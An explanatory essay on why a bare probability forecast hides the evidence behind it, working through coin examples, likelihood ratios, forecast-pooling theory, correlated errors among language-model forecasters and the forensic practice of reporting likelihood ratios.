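# Getting AI systems to report the evidence behind their probabilities

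## What a single probability leaves out

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that a claim is true when nobody yet knows whether it is. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a certain bank fails this year. Statisticians and philosophers commonly treat this probability as a degree of belief, and they use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change given new information. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make such forecasts on almost any subject. They receive a question, often with some news articles, and respond with a percentage.

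People who receive a probability usually want to use it in some further step. An analyst may need to combine forecasts from three models with her own opinion to get one figure. To do that, she has to know what evidence each forecast rests on. *Evidence* here means whatever information moved a forecaster from its starting probability to the one it stated. Quite different bodies of evidence can lead to the same stated percentage, so she can't work out the evidence from the percentage alone.

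### One coin, two people

The standard terms are easiest to learn from a small example. This one is slightly altered from Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk's *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a blog post on how two people should pool what they know. A coin is either fair or weighted, and a weighted coin lands heads 75% of the time. Jane starts by thinking there is a 20% chance the coin is weighted. This is her *prior*, the probability before she takes a piece of evidence into account. She then flips the coin five times and gets four heads and one tail.

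The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly those flips favour the weighted coin. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A head has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and a tail 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the five flips together have a ratio of 1.5⁴ × 0.5 = 2.53.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite. Jane's prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 0.25 × 2.53 = 0.63, and converting back to a probability gives 0.63/1.63, or 39%. This is her *posterior*, the probability after the evidence. Many authors prefer *log odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because they turn multiplication into addition. Jane's calculation becomes −1.39 + 0.93 = −0.46, where 0.93 is the log likelihood ratio of her flips. Any further independent evidence adds its own log likelihood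 ratio to the sum.

Now James, who had the same 20% prior, also reports 39%. Salamon and Rayhawk pointed out that the best combined answer can lie beyond both of the original beliefs, and wrote their post against the natural reflex to average them, which here would give 39%. If James made five flips of his own and also got four heads and a tail, the combined odds are 0.25 × 2.53 × 2.53 = 1.60, a probability of 62%. If he watched Jane's five flips, his report adds nothing and the answer stays at 39%.

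Partial overlap produces a wider spread than either of these. In every row below, both people saw four heads and one tail, and both correctly report 39%.

| What Jane and James saw | Distinct flips | Combined likelihood ratio | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same five flips | 4 heads, 1 tail | 2.53 | 39% |
| Ten different flips | 8 heads, 2 tails | 6.41 | 62% |
| The same four heads, but a different tail each | 4 heads, 2 tails | 1.27 | 24% |
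| The same tail, but four different heads each | 8 heads, 1 tail | 12.81 | 76% |

In the third row, two people have each moved from 20% up to 39%, but their combined evidence should put them at only 24%. They both saw the same heads, which count once, but each saw a different tail, so both tails count. Someone who hears only "39%" from each of them can't tell which row applies.

### How much evidence, and which evidence

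A single probability leaves out two things. One is the amount of evidence behind it. A third person might say 39% because that was her prior and she never saw a flip. Only a listener who knows Jane's prior can recover the strength of her evidence, by dividing her posterior odds by her prior odds (0.63/0.25 = 2.53). This is the case for reporting likelihood ratios instead of posteriors.

With only two kinds of coin, the likelihood ratio also determines how Jane should respond to the next flip. Someone who had seen 16 heads in 24 flips would also arrive at 39%, and would then update almost exactly as she does. But most questions have more than two possible answers, and then the amount of data matters too. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, compare Ahmed, who has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with Beatrice, who has seen 3 heads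 in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3. If each then sees ten more tosses, all heads, and estimates the chance from the share of heads so far, Ahmed moves to 40/110, or 0.36, and Beatrice to 13/20, or 0.65. Babic and colleagues call the property that separates them *resilience*, and object that the usual rules for averaging opinions all discard it.

A single probability also leaves out which observations the forecaster made. In mathematical models, one forecaster's private evidence is called a *signal*. Jane's five flips can come out in 2⁵ = 32 orders, each a different signal, but she has only six possible posteriors, because only the number of heads affects her answer. This compression doesn't harm Jane's own forecast, but it causes problems when somebody tries to combine her report with James's, because *overlap*, the evidence that two forecasters share, depends on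 which flips each of them saw.

To remedy this for tosses, Babic and colleagues propose adding up everyone's observations and subtracting the ones seen in common. Ignoring priors, Ahmed and Beatrice's joint estimate is (33 − shared heads)/(110 − shared tosses). If they share no tosses, the estimate is 33/110, or 0.3. If Beatrice's ten tosses were all among Ahmed's hundred, it is 30/100, the same estimate based on fewer tosses. If they share only her three heads, it falls to 30/107, or 0.28.

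They also give an example from business. The heads of marketing, finance and operations each put the chance that their company breaks even next year at 97%. Since the three probably rely on different information, the committee as a whole should be more confident than 97%. How much more depends on how far their evidence overlaps, which can't be worked out from the three probabilities. If everyone started from even odds and their evidence was completely independent, the odds would multiply to about 34,000 to 1, which no sensible committee would believe. If all three had relied on the same sales forecast, 97% would be right.

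### A calibrated forecaster can lose both

Poor calibration is a real defect in a forecaster, but fixing it would not recover the information that a single probability leaves out. *Calibration* is the usual test of a forecaster: of the events to which it gives probability p, a fraction p should happen. Language models often fall short of this. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) examined a model specially trained in forecasting. The answers it gave with about 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

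Suppose Jane flips each of 10,000 coins five times, and 2,000 of the coins are weighted. She gets four heads and a tail from about 791 of the weighted coins and 1,250 of the fair ones. She says 39% for all of these, and 791/2,041 is 39%, so her calibration is perfect. James flips each coin five times himself, and his calibration is also perfect. Among the coins for which both say 39%, about 313 are weighted and 195 are fair, so 62% are weighted. Anyone who takes their agreement to mean 39% is wrong by 23 percentage points, even though each forecaster is right on average about the coins they call 39%. If James had watched Jane's flips instead of making his own, his calibration would be just as good, but 39% of the coins they both call 39% would be weighted.

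Calibration does not show how much evidence a forecaster has either. A third forecaster who says 20% for every coin without flipping any is also perfectly calibrated.

### Where likelihood ratios fail as well

Sharing likelihood ratios fixes the problem with priors, but not the problem of dependence between observations. A commenter on Salamon and Rayhawk's post gave an example. Jane and James each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether both coins landed heads. The prior is 1/4. Both coins land heads, so each person sees one head and updates to 1/2. They appear to agree, but together they have seen two heads, so the correct probability is 1.

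Multiplying Jane's and James's likelihood ratios does not give the correct probability that both coins are heads, which is 1. If both coins are heads, Jane was certain to see a head. If they are not both heads, three equally likely outcomes remain, and her coin shows heads in one of them. Her ratio is therefore 1/(1/3) = 3, and James's ratio is also 3. The prior odds are 1 to 3, so multiplying by 3 twice gives 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4.

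The example is surprising because the tosses themselves are independent. But multiplication also requires the two observations to be independent given that the claim is true, and independent given that it is false. The second condition fails here because if the coins are not both heads and Jane sees a head, James cannot see one.

Multiplying the ratios can also make the combined forecast too high. Suppose two coins are hidden, and Jane and James each look at one picked at random, without knowing whether they are looking at the same coin. Both see heads. Their ratios are 3 and 3 as before, and multiplying again gives a probability of 3/4, but counting the cases gives 2/3, because they may have looked at the same coin. So always pushing the combined forecast towards the extremes, or always pulling it back, would be wrong in one of the two cases.

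Jane and James could still reach certainty by exchanging only probabilities. When James says "1/2", Jane can reason that he would have said 0 if he had seen a tail, so he must have seen a head. Wei Dai (2009), in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, argues that such exchanges generally work this way, with each party deducing what the other must have observed rather than drifting towards the other's belief. Each has to know exactly what the other could have seen and what they would have said in every case, and a single mistake ruins the chain of deductions. Dai concludes that people would do much better to tell each other their information directly. In the coin example, "I saw a head" is plainly the better message. In other cases, nobody can list everything that bears on an opinion. There are also formal results on how much accuracy is lost when forecasters exchange only the numbers.

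### What a language model has to go on

Jane can say "I saw a head" because she knows what she saw. The equivalent for a language model is less clear because its evidence can come from different places. Some is in the text the user supplies, called the prompt, and some is in pages that a search tool retrieves while the model works. The rest comes from training, which set the model's numerical weights by having it predict enormous quantities of text. Researchers call knowledge from training *parametric* knowledge.

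A single probability doesn't show whether a forecast came from a relevant article or from the model's memory, and readers should care which. In the study by Sarfati and colleagues, the forecasting model got 86–94% of questions right when the retrieved news articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26–33% when they didn't and it had to rely on its training. Part of that gap must reflect the questions, since an event already in the news is easier to foresee.

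If two models read the same article in their prompts or retrieved pages, anyone with both reading lists can see the overlap and count the article once. Training leaves no such list, because a model doesn't record which document taught it what. Asking models to cite sources from memory has worked poorly. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which 86% and 91% of such references were invented, though those models are now old. Huang and colleagues got better results from two small models by training them further on documents tied to their titles, both from title to fact and from fact to title. Citation precision rose by up to 30 percentage points over a simpler method of attaching titles, but this covers only the documents included in the extra training.

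Even when a model is given passages to read, it can answer from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had models answer questions from retrieved passages, then picked a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have taken it from memory. Depending on the model, this happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. These rates depend partly on the replacement chosen. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off, presumably because an absurd date is easier to disbelieve. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage, which is more troubling than the rates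 themselves because a reader would take those citations for the evidence.

One could ask the model whether it used the document or its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context or Knowledge*, testing four models on simple facts such as the capital of France. They found that the reply depends on internal state left over from producing the answer. Swapping the document afterwards never changed the reply, but transplanting that state from another run, with the wording of the question and answer held fixed, changed it every time. So the reply is more than a guess made by rereading the text. The experiments don't show whether the state records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was there. Even a truthful "own knowledge" would name only the kind of evidence, as if James had said that he had seen some flips.

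Tracing training evidence from outside is also hard, especially when documents overlap. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They tried methods that estimate how much each training document influenced an answer. When one document stated each fact, TRAK, the best of these methods, found it about 90% of the time. When fifty differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK's success rate fell below 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Changing how these methods score individual words recovered much of the loss in this artificial setting. On ordinary training text, *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the documents such methods pick out are relevant on average but do not always contain the property in question.

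Most facts that matter to a forecast appear on far more than fifty pages. Removing any one page from the training data would probably leave the answer unchanged, so no single page is the source. Two models from different companies, trained on much the same public web, may well have learned a fact from the same pages, like two people who watched the same five coin flips. Neither model could list the pages it learned from to reveal the overlap.

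## How much accuracy is lost when only probabilities are combined

People combine models' forecasts even though it is hard to see how much their evidence overlaps. When people have only the probabilities, they use a *pooling rule*, a formula that turns several probabilities into one. Each common rule is right for some pattern of shared evidence and wrong for others, so choosing a rule amounts to guessing the pattern.

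### Three pooling rules

The simplest rule is to average the probabilities, so forecasts of 50% and 99% become 74.5%. Another rule averages the log odds and converts the result back to a probability. This gives confident forecasts more influence, so the same two forecasts become 91%. *Extremizing* starts from either average and moves it further from 50%, for instance by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1. The usual reason is that each forecaster is cautious because of what it doesn't know, but the group as a whole knows more.

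Averaging works well when forecasters have the same evidence and differ only by random error. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt come close to this, since they differ mostly by noise, which averaging reduces. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, found that the average of ten forecasts was much more accurate than one forecast picked at random. It measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

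*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out a proof that the Brier score of an averaged probability is never worse than the average of the separate Brier scores. Averaging log odds has no such guarantee. Suppose an event forecast at 50% and 99% does not happen. The two forecasts score 0.25 and 0.98, or 0.62 on average. Their mean, 74.5%, scores better at 0.56, but their log odds average, 91%, scores worse at 0.83. If the event does happen, the log odds average scores better than the mean, with 0.01 against 0.07. Averaging log odds is the natural choice when errors are as likely to double a forecaster's odds as to halve them.

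Log odds are also the scale on which independent evidence adds up. If several forecasters start from even odds and have independent evidence, the right log odds are the sum of theirs, which is the average multiplied by the number of forecasters. If they all have the same evidence, the average itself is right. If their evidence partly overlaps, the right multiplier is usually somewhere in between, but not always. In the coin example, two reports of 39% justified a probability of only 24%, which takes a multiplier greater than 2.

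The push also has to be away from the prior, not away from 50%. Jane and James each started at 20% and reached 39%. If they saw separate flips, the combined probability should be 62%, but pushing 39% away from 50% would lower it.

### Why spread-out evidence justifies a more extreme forecast

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) built a model to explain why extremizing so often works. They imagine a large pool of small pieces of information, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the whole pool adds up to more than zero, so its prior probability is 50%. Each forecaster sees the total of some share of the pool, which may overlap with other forecasters' shares, and gives the correct probability given that total. Satopää and colleagues call this the *partial information framework*.

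In their model, the pieces follow a normal distribution. A forecaster who has seen a share δ of the pool, with pieces that total X, gives the probability Φ(X/√(1−δ)), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to that point. Suppose two forecasters have each seen 30% of the pool, and each has a total of 0.44. Each gives Φ(0.44/√0.7), or 70%.

If they saw the same 30%, the right combined forecast is also 70%. If they saw separate shares, their totals add to 0.88 and only 40% of the pool remains unseen, so the right forecast is Φ(0.88/√0.4), or 92%. This forecast is more extreme because there is more evidence in favour and less unseen evidence that could reverse it. If half of each share is common to both, the right forecast from the two reports is about 77%. Averaging gives 70% in all three cases.

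Multiplying the odds would give 84% instead of 92%. It fails here for the same reason it failed when Jane and James each tossed a coin and the question was whether both landed heads. In both cases the pieces of evidence make up the outcome, so they are independent before the outcome is known but not once it is given. Even when two forecasters share no evidence, then, the right rule for combining their probabilities depends on how their evidence relates to the event.

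Satopää and colleagues proved that whenever forecasters have different information, the average of their forecasts, taken on a scale very similar to log odds, is more likely to need to be made more extreme than less extreme. This explains why extremizing improves results over large sets of questions. It doesn't determine how much to extremize on a particular question, where the ideal factor can be any number, even a negative one. The result also assumes that every forecaster is calibrated. An overconfident model's forecasts may need to be made less extreme, whatever its evidence.

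### Guarantees for someone who does not know the overlap

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) examines what a rule for combining forecasts on a yes-or-no question can guarantee when the analyst knows nothing about how the forecasters' evidence is related. The forecasters share a prior, see private signals and correctly apply Bayes' rule. The analyst sees only their forecasts, and only once, so she has no track record to learn from. The paper compares her with an imaginary expert who sees every signal and knows how the signals arise. Her *regret* is the expected squared difference between her forecast and that expert's, in the situation worst for her rule.

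With no restriction on the situation, the analyst can guarantee nothing useful even with two experts. Suppose each expert privately sees one fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Each expert says 50% whatever the coin shows, while someone who saw both coins would know the answer. The analyst can do no better than 50%, which is always 0.5 away from the truth, so her regret is 0.25. She would have the same regret if she ignored the experts and always said 50%.

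Knowing something about how the experts' information is related helps a great deal. If one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but the analyst can't tell which, the best rule has a regret of about 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for plain averaging. Averaging does worst when one expert knows the answer and the other knows nothing, which leaves the average at 25% or 75%. Following whichever expert gives the more extreme probability is even worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714.

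Arieli and colleagues also considered two experts whose signals are independent given the outcome. An analyst who knew the prior could combine their forecasts perfectly. Without it, she uses the average of the two forecasts as a guess. For a wet day in Tel Aviv, one weather service gave 60% and another 90%. The guessed prior is 75%, and the combined odds are 1.5 × 9/3 = 4.5, or 82%. If the true prior were 20%, the same forecasts would imply 98%. Even so, the regret of this rule is never more than 0.026. With many such experts and an unknown prior, however, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee rises back towards 0.25.

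Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) use a less demanding standard in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. They consider rules for combining the estimates of a numerical quantity from any number of experts, k. A rule's score is the amount it reduces expected squared error compared with stating the prior, divided by the reduction that someone with all the experts' signals would achieve. A score of 1 means the rule does as well as that person, and 0 means it does no better than the prior.

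The matching coins give a score of 0, so guaranteeing a higher score again requires an assumption. A natural one is diminishing returns, which means that a signal is never worth more when added to a larger set of signals than to a smaller set it contains. Under this assumption, picking one expert at random and repeating that expert's forecast guarantees a score of 1/k, and Neyman and Roughgarden proved that no rule can guarantee more.

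The proof's construction is easiest to follow with two experts. On half of all occasions, each expert knows the answer. On the other half, each holds one part of a code that is useless without the other. The experts know which kind of occasion it is. On average, one expert's signal is worth half of full knowledge and the other's adds the remaining half, so returns never increase. But when the code is split, both experts report the prior, and no formula can recover the answer from those reports. The analyst therefore scores 1/2 overall, the same as from a random expert.

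Better guarantees need a stricter condition, which Neyman and Roughgarden call *projective substitutes*. It requires that whenever one more signal becomes public, any group of experts can predict any other group's estimate at least as well as before. This rules out split codes. The guaranteed scores are then:

| Number of experts | Random expert | Average | Average pushed away from a known prior |
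|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

The scores fall as experts are added because the standard of comparison is a forecast based on everything the experts jointly know, and that forecast can improve faster than any rule's. Much of the loss comes from not knowing how much the experts' information overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden considered a case in which the experts' signals are either all identical or all independent, and the analyst can't tell which. In that case, no fixed amount of extremizing can guarantee a score above 4k/(k+1)² for k experts, which is 0.44 for seven.

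These are worst cases, and an analyst with a long record can do better. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated weather forecasters. Over three equally long periods, one gives the chance of rain as 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the other gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Both can be calibrated only if it rains 2/3 of the time in the first and last periods and never in the middle one, when both forecasts are 1/3. The analyst can work this out from the forecasts alone. Guo and colleagues chose the numbers to make this possible, and in general calibration only narrows the range of answers.

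### What is lost even when the overlap is known

Measuring the overlap between experts' evidence may not solve the problem, as Babichenko and Garber (2018) show in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*. In their example, the prior is 50%, and three clues each point to the right answer 75% of the time, independently. One expert sees clues 1 and 2, and the other sees clues 2 and 3. Whether the clues read no, yes, no or yes, no, yes, each expert sees one clue each way and reports 50%. Given all three clues, however, the probability of yes is 25% in the first case and 75% in the second. An analyst who receives only the experts' probabilities cannot tell the two cases apart, even knowing who sees which clue.

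One of these two cases occurs 3 times in 16. Babichenko and Garber proved that an analyst can learn the ideal rule from a record of past outcomes if the experts' forecasts determine every separate clue, which requires at least as many experts as clues. Language models have learned far more facts than there are models, so the result doesn't apply to them.

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, worked out how much a *rationale*, a written explanation of the evidence behind a forecast, could recover. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all earlier reports. The model has five quantities:

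- t is the number of forecasters so far.
- λ (lambda) is the log likelihood ratio of one forecaster's own evidence.
- τ (tau) is the average size of λ in the direction of the truth. It serves as the unit: one typical forecaster's evidence is worth one τ.
- ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a forecaster's evidence that any one other forecaster also has.
- α (alpha), above 0 and at most 1, sets how quickly later forecasters run out of new things to add.

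Everyone shares a prior, knows these quantities and reports honestly. Each forecaster's signal follows a normal distribution with mean μ if the claim is true and −μ if it is false, and with variance σ² either way. Then λ is the signal times 2μ/σ², and τ is 2μ²/σ².

Without rationales, a reader does best to give every λ the same weight, 1/(1 + (t−1)ρ), and add the weighted values to the prior log odds. The weight is 1 when ρ = 0, so the evidence adds up, and falls to 1/t when ρ = 1, which gives an ordinary average. The formula thus also gives the right amount of extremizing. For two forecasters with ρ = 0.5, each weight is 2/3, so the weighted sum is 1.33 times the average λ.

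With rationales, the reader can see which evidence is new and add only that. The first forecaster contributes 1 unit, and each later forecaster t contributes (1−ρ)^(1 + (t−2)α). With ρ = 0.5, the second forecaster adds half a unit. Together, the two forecasters move the expected log odds by 1.5 units with rationales and by 1.33 without them.

The missing 0.17 is lost because a reader with only the two forecasts can't give every piece of evidence its correct weight. Both forecasters have the shared evidence A, and each also has private evidence, B for the first and C for the second. A, B and C are each worth half a unit on average. The first forecaster reports A + B and the second reports A + C. A reader with rationales can add A + B + C, which is worth 1.5 units. A reader with only the two sums gives each a weight of 2/3, so A counts 4/3 times and B and C count 2/3 times each. No other weights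 do better, because the reader can't reduce the double-counting of A without also discounting B and C.

The gap widens as more forecasters report. These are the expected log odds, in units of τ, for ρ = 0.5:

| Forecasters | Without rationales | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
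| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 2.71 |

When α = 1, each forecaster after the first brings half as much new evidence as the one before. Rationales then help readers approach the limit of 2 units faster but don't change the limit. When α = 0.5, later forecasters still bring much new evidence, and readers who see only numbers never catch up with those who see rationales. If one unit is a log odds of 1 and the prior is 50%, the limits of 2 and 2.71 correspond to probabilities of 88% and 94%.

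The comparison makes favorable assumptions about both methods. It assumes that a reader who sees only the probabilities knows ρ. Such a reader rarely would, and might add the two log likelihood ratios and get 2 units instead of 1.33. The model also assumes that a rationale reveals exactly which evidence its writer used. Srinivasan and colleagues go on to design payments meant to make people write such rationales.

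### When exchanging numbers is enough

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) summarises results that make a reasonable case that rationales are unnecessary. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and apply Bayes' rule, their probabilities must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that the two can reach this agreement by taking turns to announce their probabilities, and that they stop revising after finitely many turns. Scott Aaronson later showed that they can reach approximate agreement quickly, in a number of messages that depends on how close the agreement must be and not on how much each person knows.

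Taking turns is more powerful than giving two numbers to an analyst, because each person can use her own evidence to deduce what the other saw, as Jane did when James said "1/2". In Babichenko and Garber's example, the second expert has seen clue 2, so she can deduce clue 1 when she hears "50%". She then moves to 25% or 75%, depending on the clues. The outside analyst can't deduce clue 1 because she hasn't seen clue 2.

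But people can agree without having pooled their evidence. In the matching-coins case, both people start at 50%, agree at once and never learn anything. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus and proved that it cannot occur if the signals are independent given the outcome. They measure the value of a signal by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the outcome for someone who has heard all the announcements so far. For such signals, if no person's private signal is worth more than a small amount ε, all n private signals together are worth at most nε. When people announce their exact probabilities, one round is enough to pool their evidence. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, independently proved a similar result for signals with diminishing returns.

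So probabilities alone are enough when the evidence is conditionally independent, provided that everyone shares a prior and knows what kinds of evidence the others might have. If Jane and James each make their own flips, a rationale adds nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives the same result, with the two kinds of reader doing equally well at ρ = 0.

### Whether language models have independent evidence

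Language models are conditionally independent if, once the right answer is known, one model's output doesn't help predict another's. This is doubtful for models trained on much of the same text, and most measurements are evidence against it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

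Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed, which suggests that improving accuracy won't remove the problem. Some of the agreement may come from wrong answers that anyone would find plausible. That still breaks the condition, because one model's mistake helps to predict another's.

Shared mistakes limit how accurate voting can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

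Multiple-choice answers are not probabilities, so a numerical measure is also useful. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59, and in three other data sets the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.60. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation. At 0.59, thirty estimates are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65 independent ones. The same formula gives the total weight in Srinivasan and colleagues' model, and it implies that estimates from any number of these small models would be worth no more than 1.7 independent ones.

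*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is weaker evidence than it looks that AI models make similar errors when forecasting real events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to a single oracle with some noise. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. This alone produces a high correlation, because every model's error is negative or zero if the event happens and positive or zero if it doesn't.

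Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and two forecasters each get a separate clue that is right 75% of the time and say 75% or 25% accordingly. Their errors have a correlation of 0.75, even though their evidence is independent given the outcome. Their Brier score is 0.19, close to the 0.16–0.18 of Spiro's models, so independent evidence of this quality could produce a correlation of roughly 0.77. A better test would compute the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no.

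*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared AI models' forecasts on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. The strongest off-the-shelf models gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b differed more from the others. Models could also give similar forecasts because they are all well informed, so the similarity doesn't establish how much evidence they share.

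Pooling forecasts has also had mixed results. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 models ranked business ventures whose results were still unknown. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the eventual results. Combining it with another strong model gave 0.77, a difference that could be due to chance, and every larger combination did worse than the best model alone.

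An analyst can at least control the evidence she supplies. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which each agent received a different part of the evidence. Those agents were less prone to herding than agents who all had the same material, and they revised their forecasts more. The survey recommends that researchers report how much the evidence overlaps. They can do this for documents in a prompt, but the models still have things in common from training that a probability alone would not reveal.

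## Ways to write the evidence down

A model can report the evidence behind a probability in several forms. Suppose someone asks a language model whether a city's new metro line will open by 30 June. One in five comparable lines has opened on time, so the model starts at 20%. It then reads three documents and moves to 60%.

| Form | The forecast |
|---|---|
| Probability alone | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | The evidence is 6 times more probable if the line opens by 30 June than if it doesn't |
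| Probability and confidence | 60%, low confidence |
| Itemised list | Start at 20%. The operator announces that test trains are running: ×4. An inspector reports signal faults: ×0.5. A newspaper reports that the drivers have finished training: ×3. Result: 60% |
| Conditional probabilities | 60% now, 85% if inspectors approve the signals by 1 May, 10% if they don't |
| Raw evidence | The three documents in full, with the records of comparable lines |

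The multipliers in the list are likelihood ratios. The prior odds are 0.25, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

### Likelihood ratios in court

A likelihood ratio lets readers keep their own priors, so an engineer who had put the metro's chance at 50% would move to 86%.

Many forensic scientists report likelihood ratios for this reason. A scientist who gave the probability that a suspect left a bloodstain would need a prior, so she would have to weigh alibis and witnesses she knows nothing about. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) calls this overreach, since that judgement belongs to the judge and jury. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* gives an example from a doping case. A scientist can work out how probable the DNA results are if the urine came from the athlete's sister, but she needs more than the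 results to work out how probable it is that the urine came from a sister, since that depends partly on whether the athlete has one.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, ties the precision of a ratio to the data behind it. An expert with a large and relevant data set gives two significant figures for ratios of 10 or more. With limited data, she gives only an order of magnitude and a phrase from a fixed scale, on which 10–100 is "more probable" and 100–1,000 is "much more probable". If she has only her experience, she gives only the phrase and warns that other experts may differ. Nobody may convert the phrase back into a number. By this standard, a model with no data behind its "×4" should not give a number.

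Likelihood ratios are short to write, but readers easily mistake them for odds. If the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 100,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to only 1 to 100. A reader who commits the *prosecutor's fallacy* takes the 1,000 as the odds of guilt and concludes that guilt is nearly certain.

A ratio can also depend on an unstated part of the prior. Suppose the probability that test trains would be running by now is 80% if the line will open on time, 40% if it will open late, and 0% if the city will cancel it. A forecaster who thinks late opening and cancellation are equally likely gets a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, while one who rules out cancellation gets 0.8/0.4 = 2. They agree on how likely the evidence is under each outcome and differ only on how likely cancellation is if the line doesn't open by 30 June. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving the probability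 of the evidence under each alternative separately, though this makes the report longer.

### Whose likelihood ratio goes into Bayes' rule

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raised a more basic objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They argued that Bayes' rule applies within one person's beliefs. A juror's posterior odds are her own prior odds times her own likelihood ratio. The expert's ratio depends on modelling choices that she might not share, so Bayesian theory does not support substituting it for hers.

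Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, argue that a juror should instead treat the expert's statement as new evidence and ask how probable that statement would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose an expert says that glass on a suspect's clothes came from a certain broken window. A juror who knows only that experts say this more often when it is true might reasonably put the two probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, a ratio of 2. If she then learns that in many tests the expert said it in 95% of true cases and 5% of false ones, her ratio rises toward 0.95/0.05 = 19.

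The forensic scientists Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) called the objection a straw man in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*. They agreed that jurors must form their own likelihood ratio and said that nobody had ever proposed otherwise. In practice, the expert explains her methods, lawyers cross-examine her, and the jury accepts, rejects or adapts her figure.

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2018), a commentary that reuses Lund and Iyer's title, relies on a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that the value of evidence depends only on the likelihood ratio. The proof assumes that the value depends only on x, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and y, its probability if the claim is false. Suppose we add an irrelevant fact, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss, that has probability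 θ whether or not the claim is true. The two probabilities become θx and θy, but the value of the evidence can't have changed. Only a function of x/y, the likelihood ratio, stays the same for every θ.

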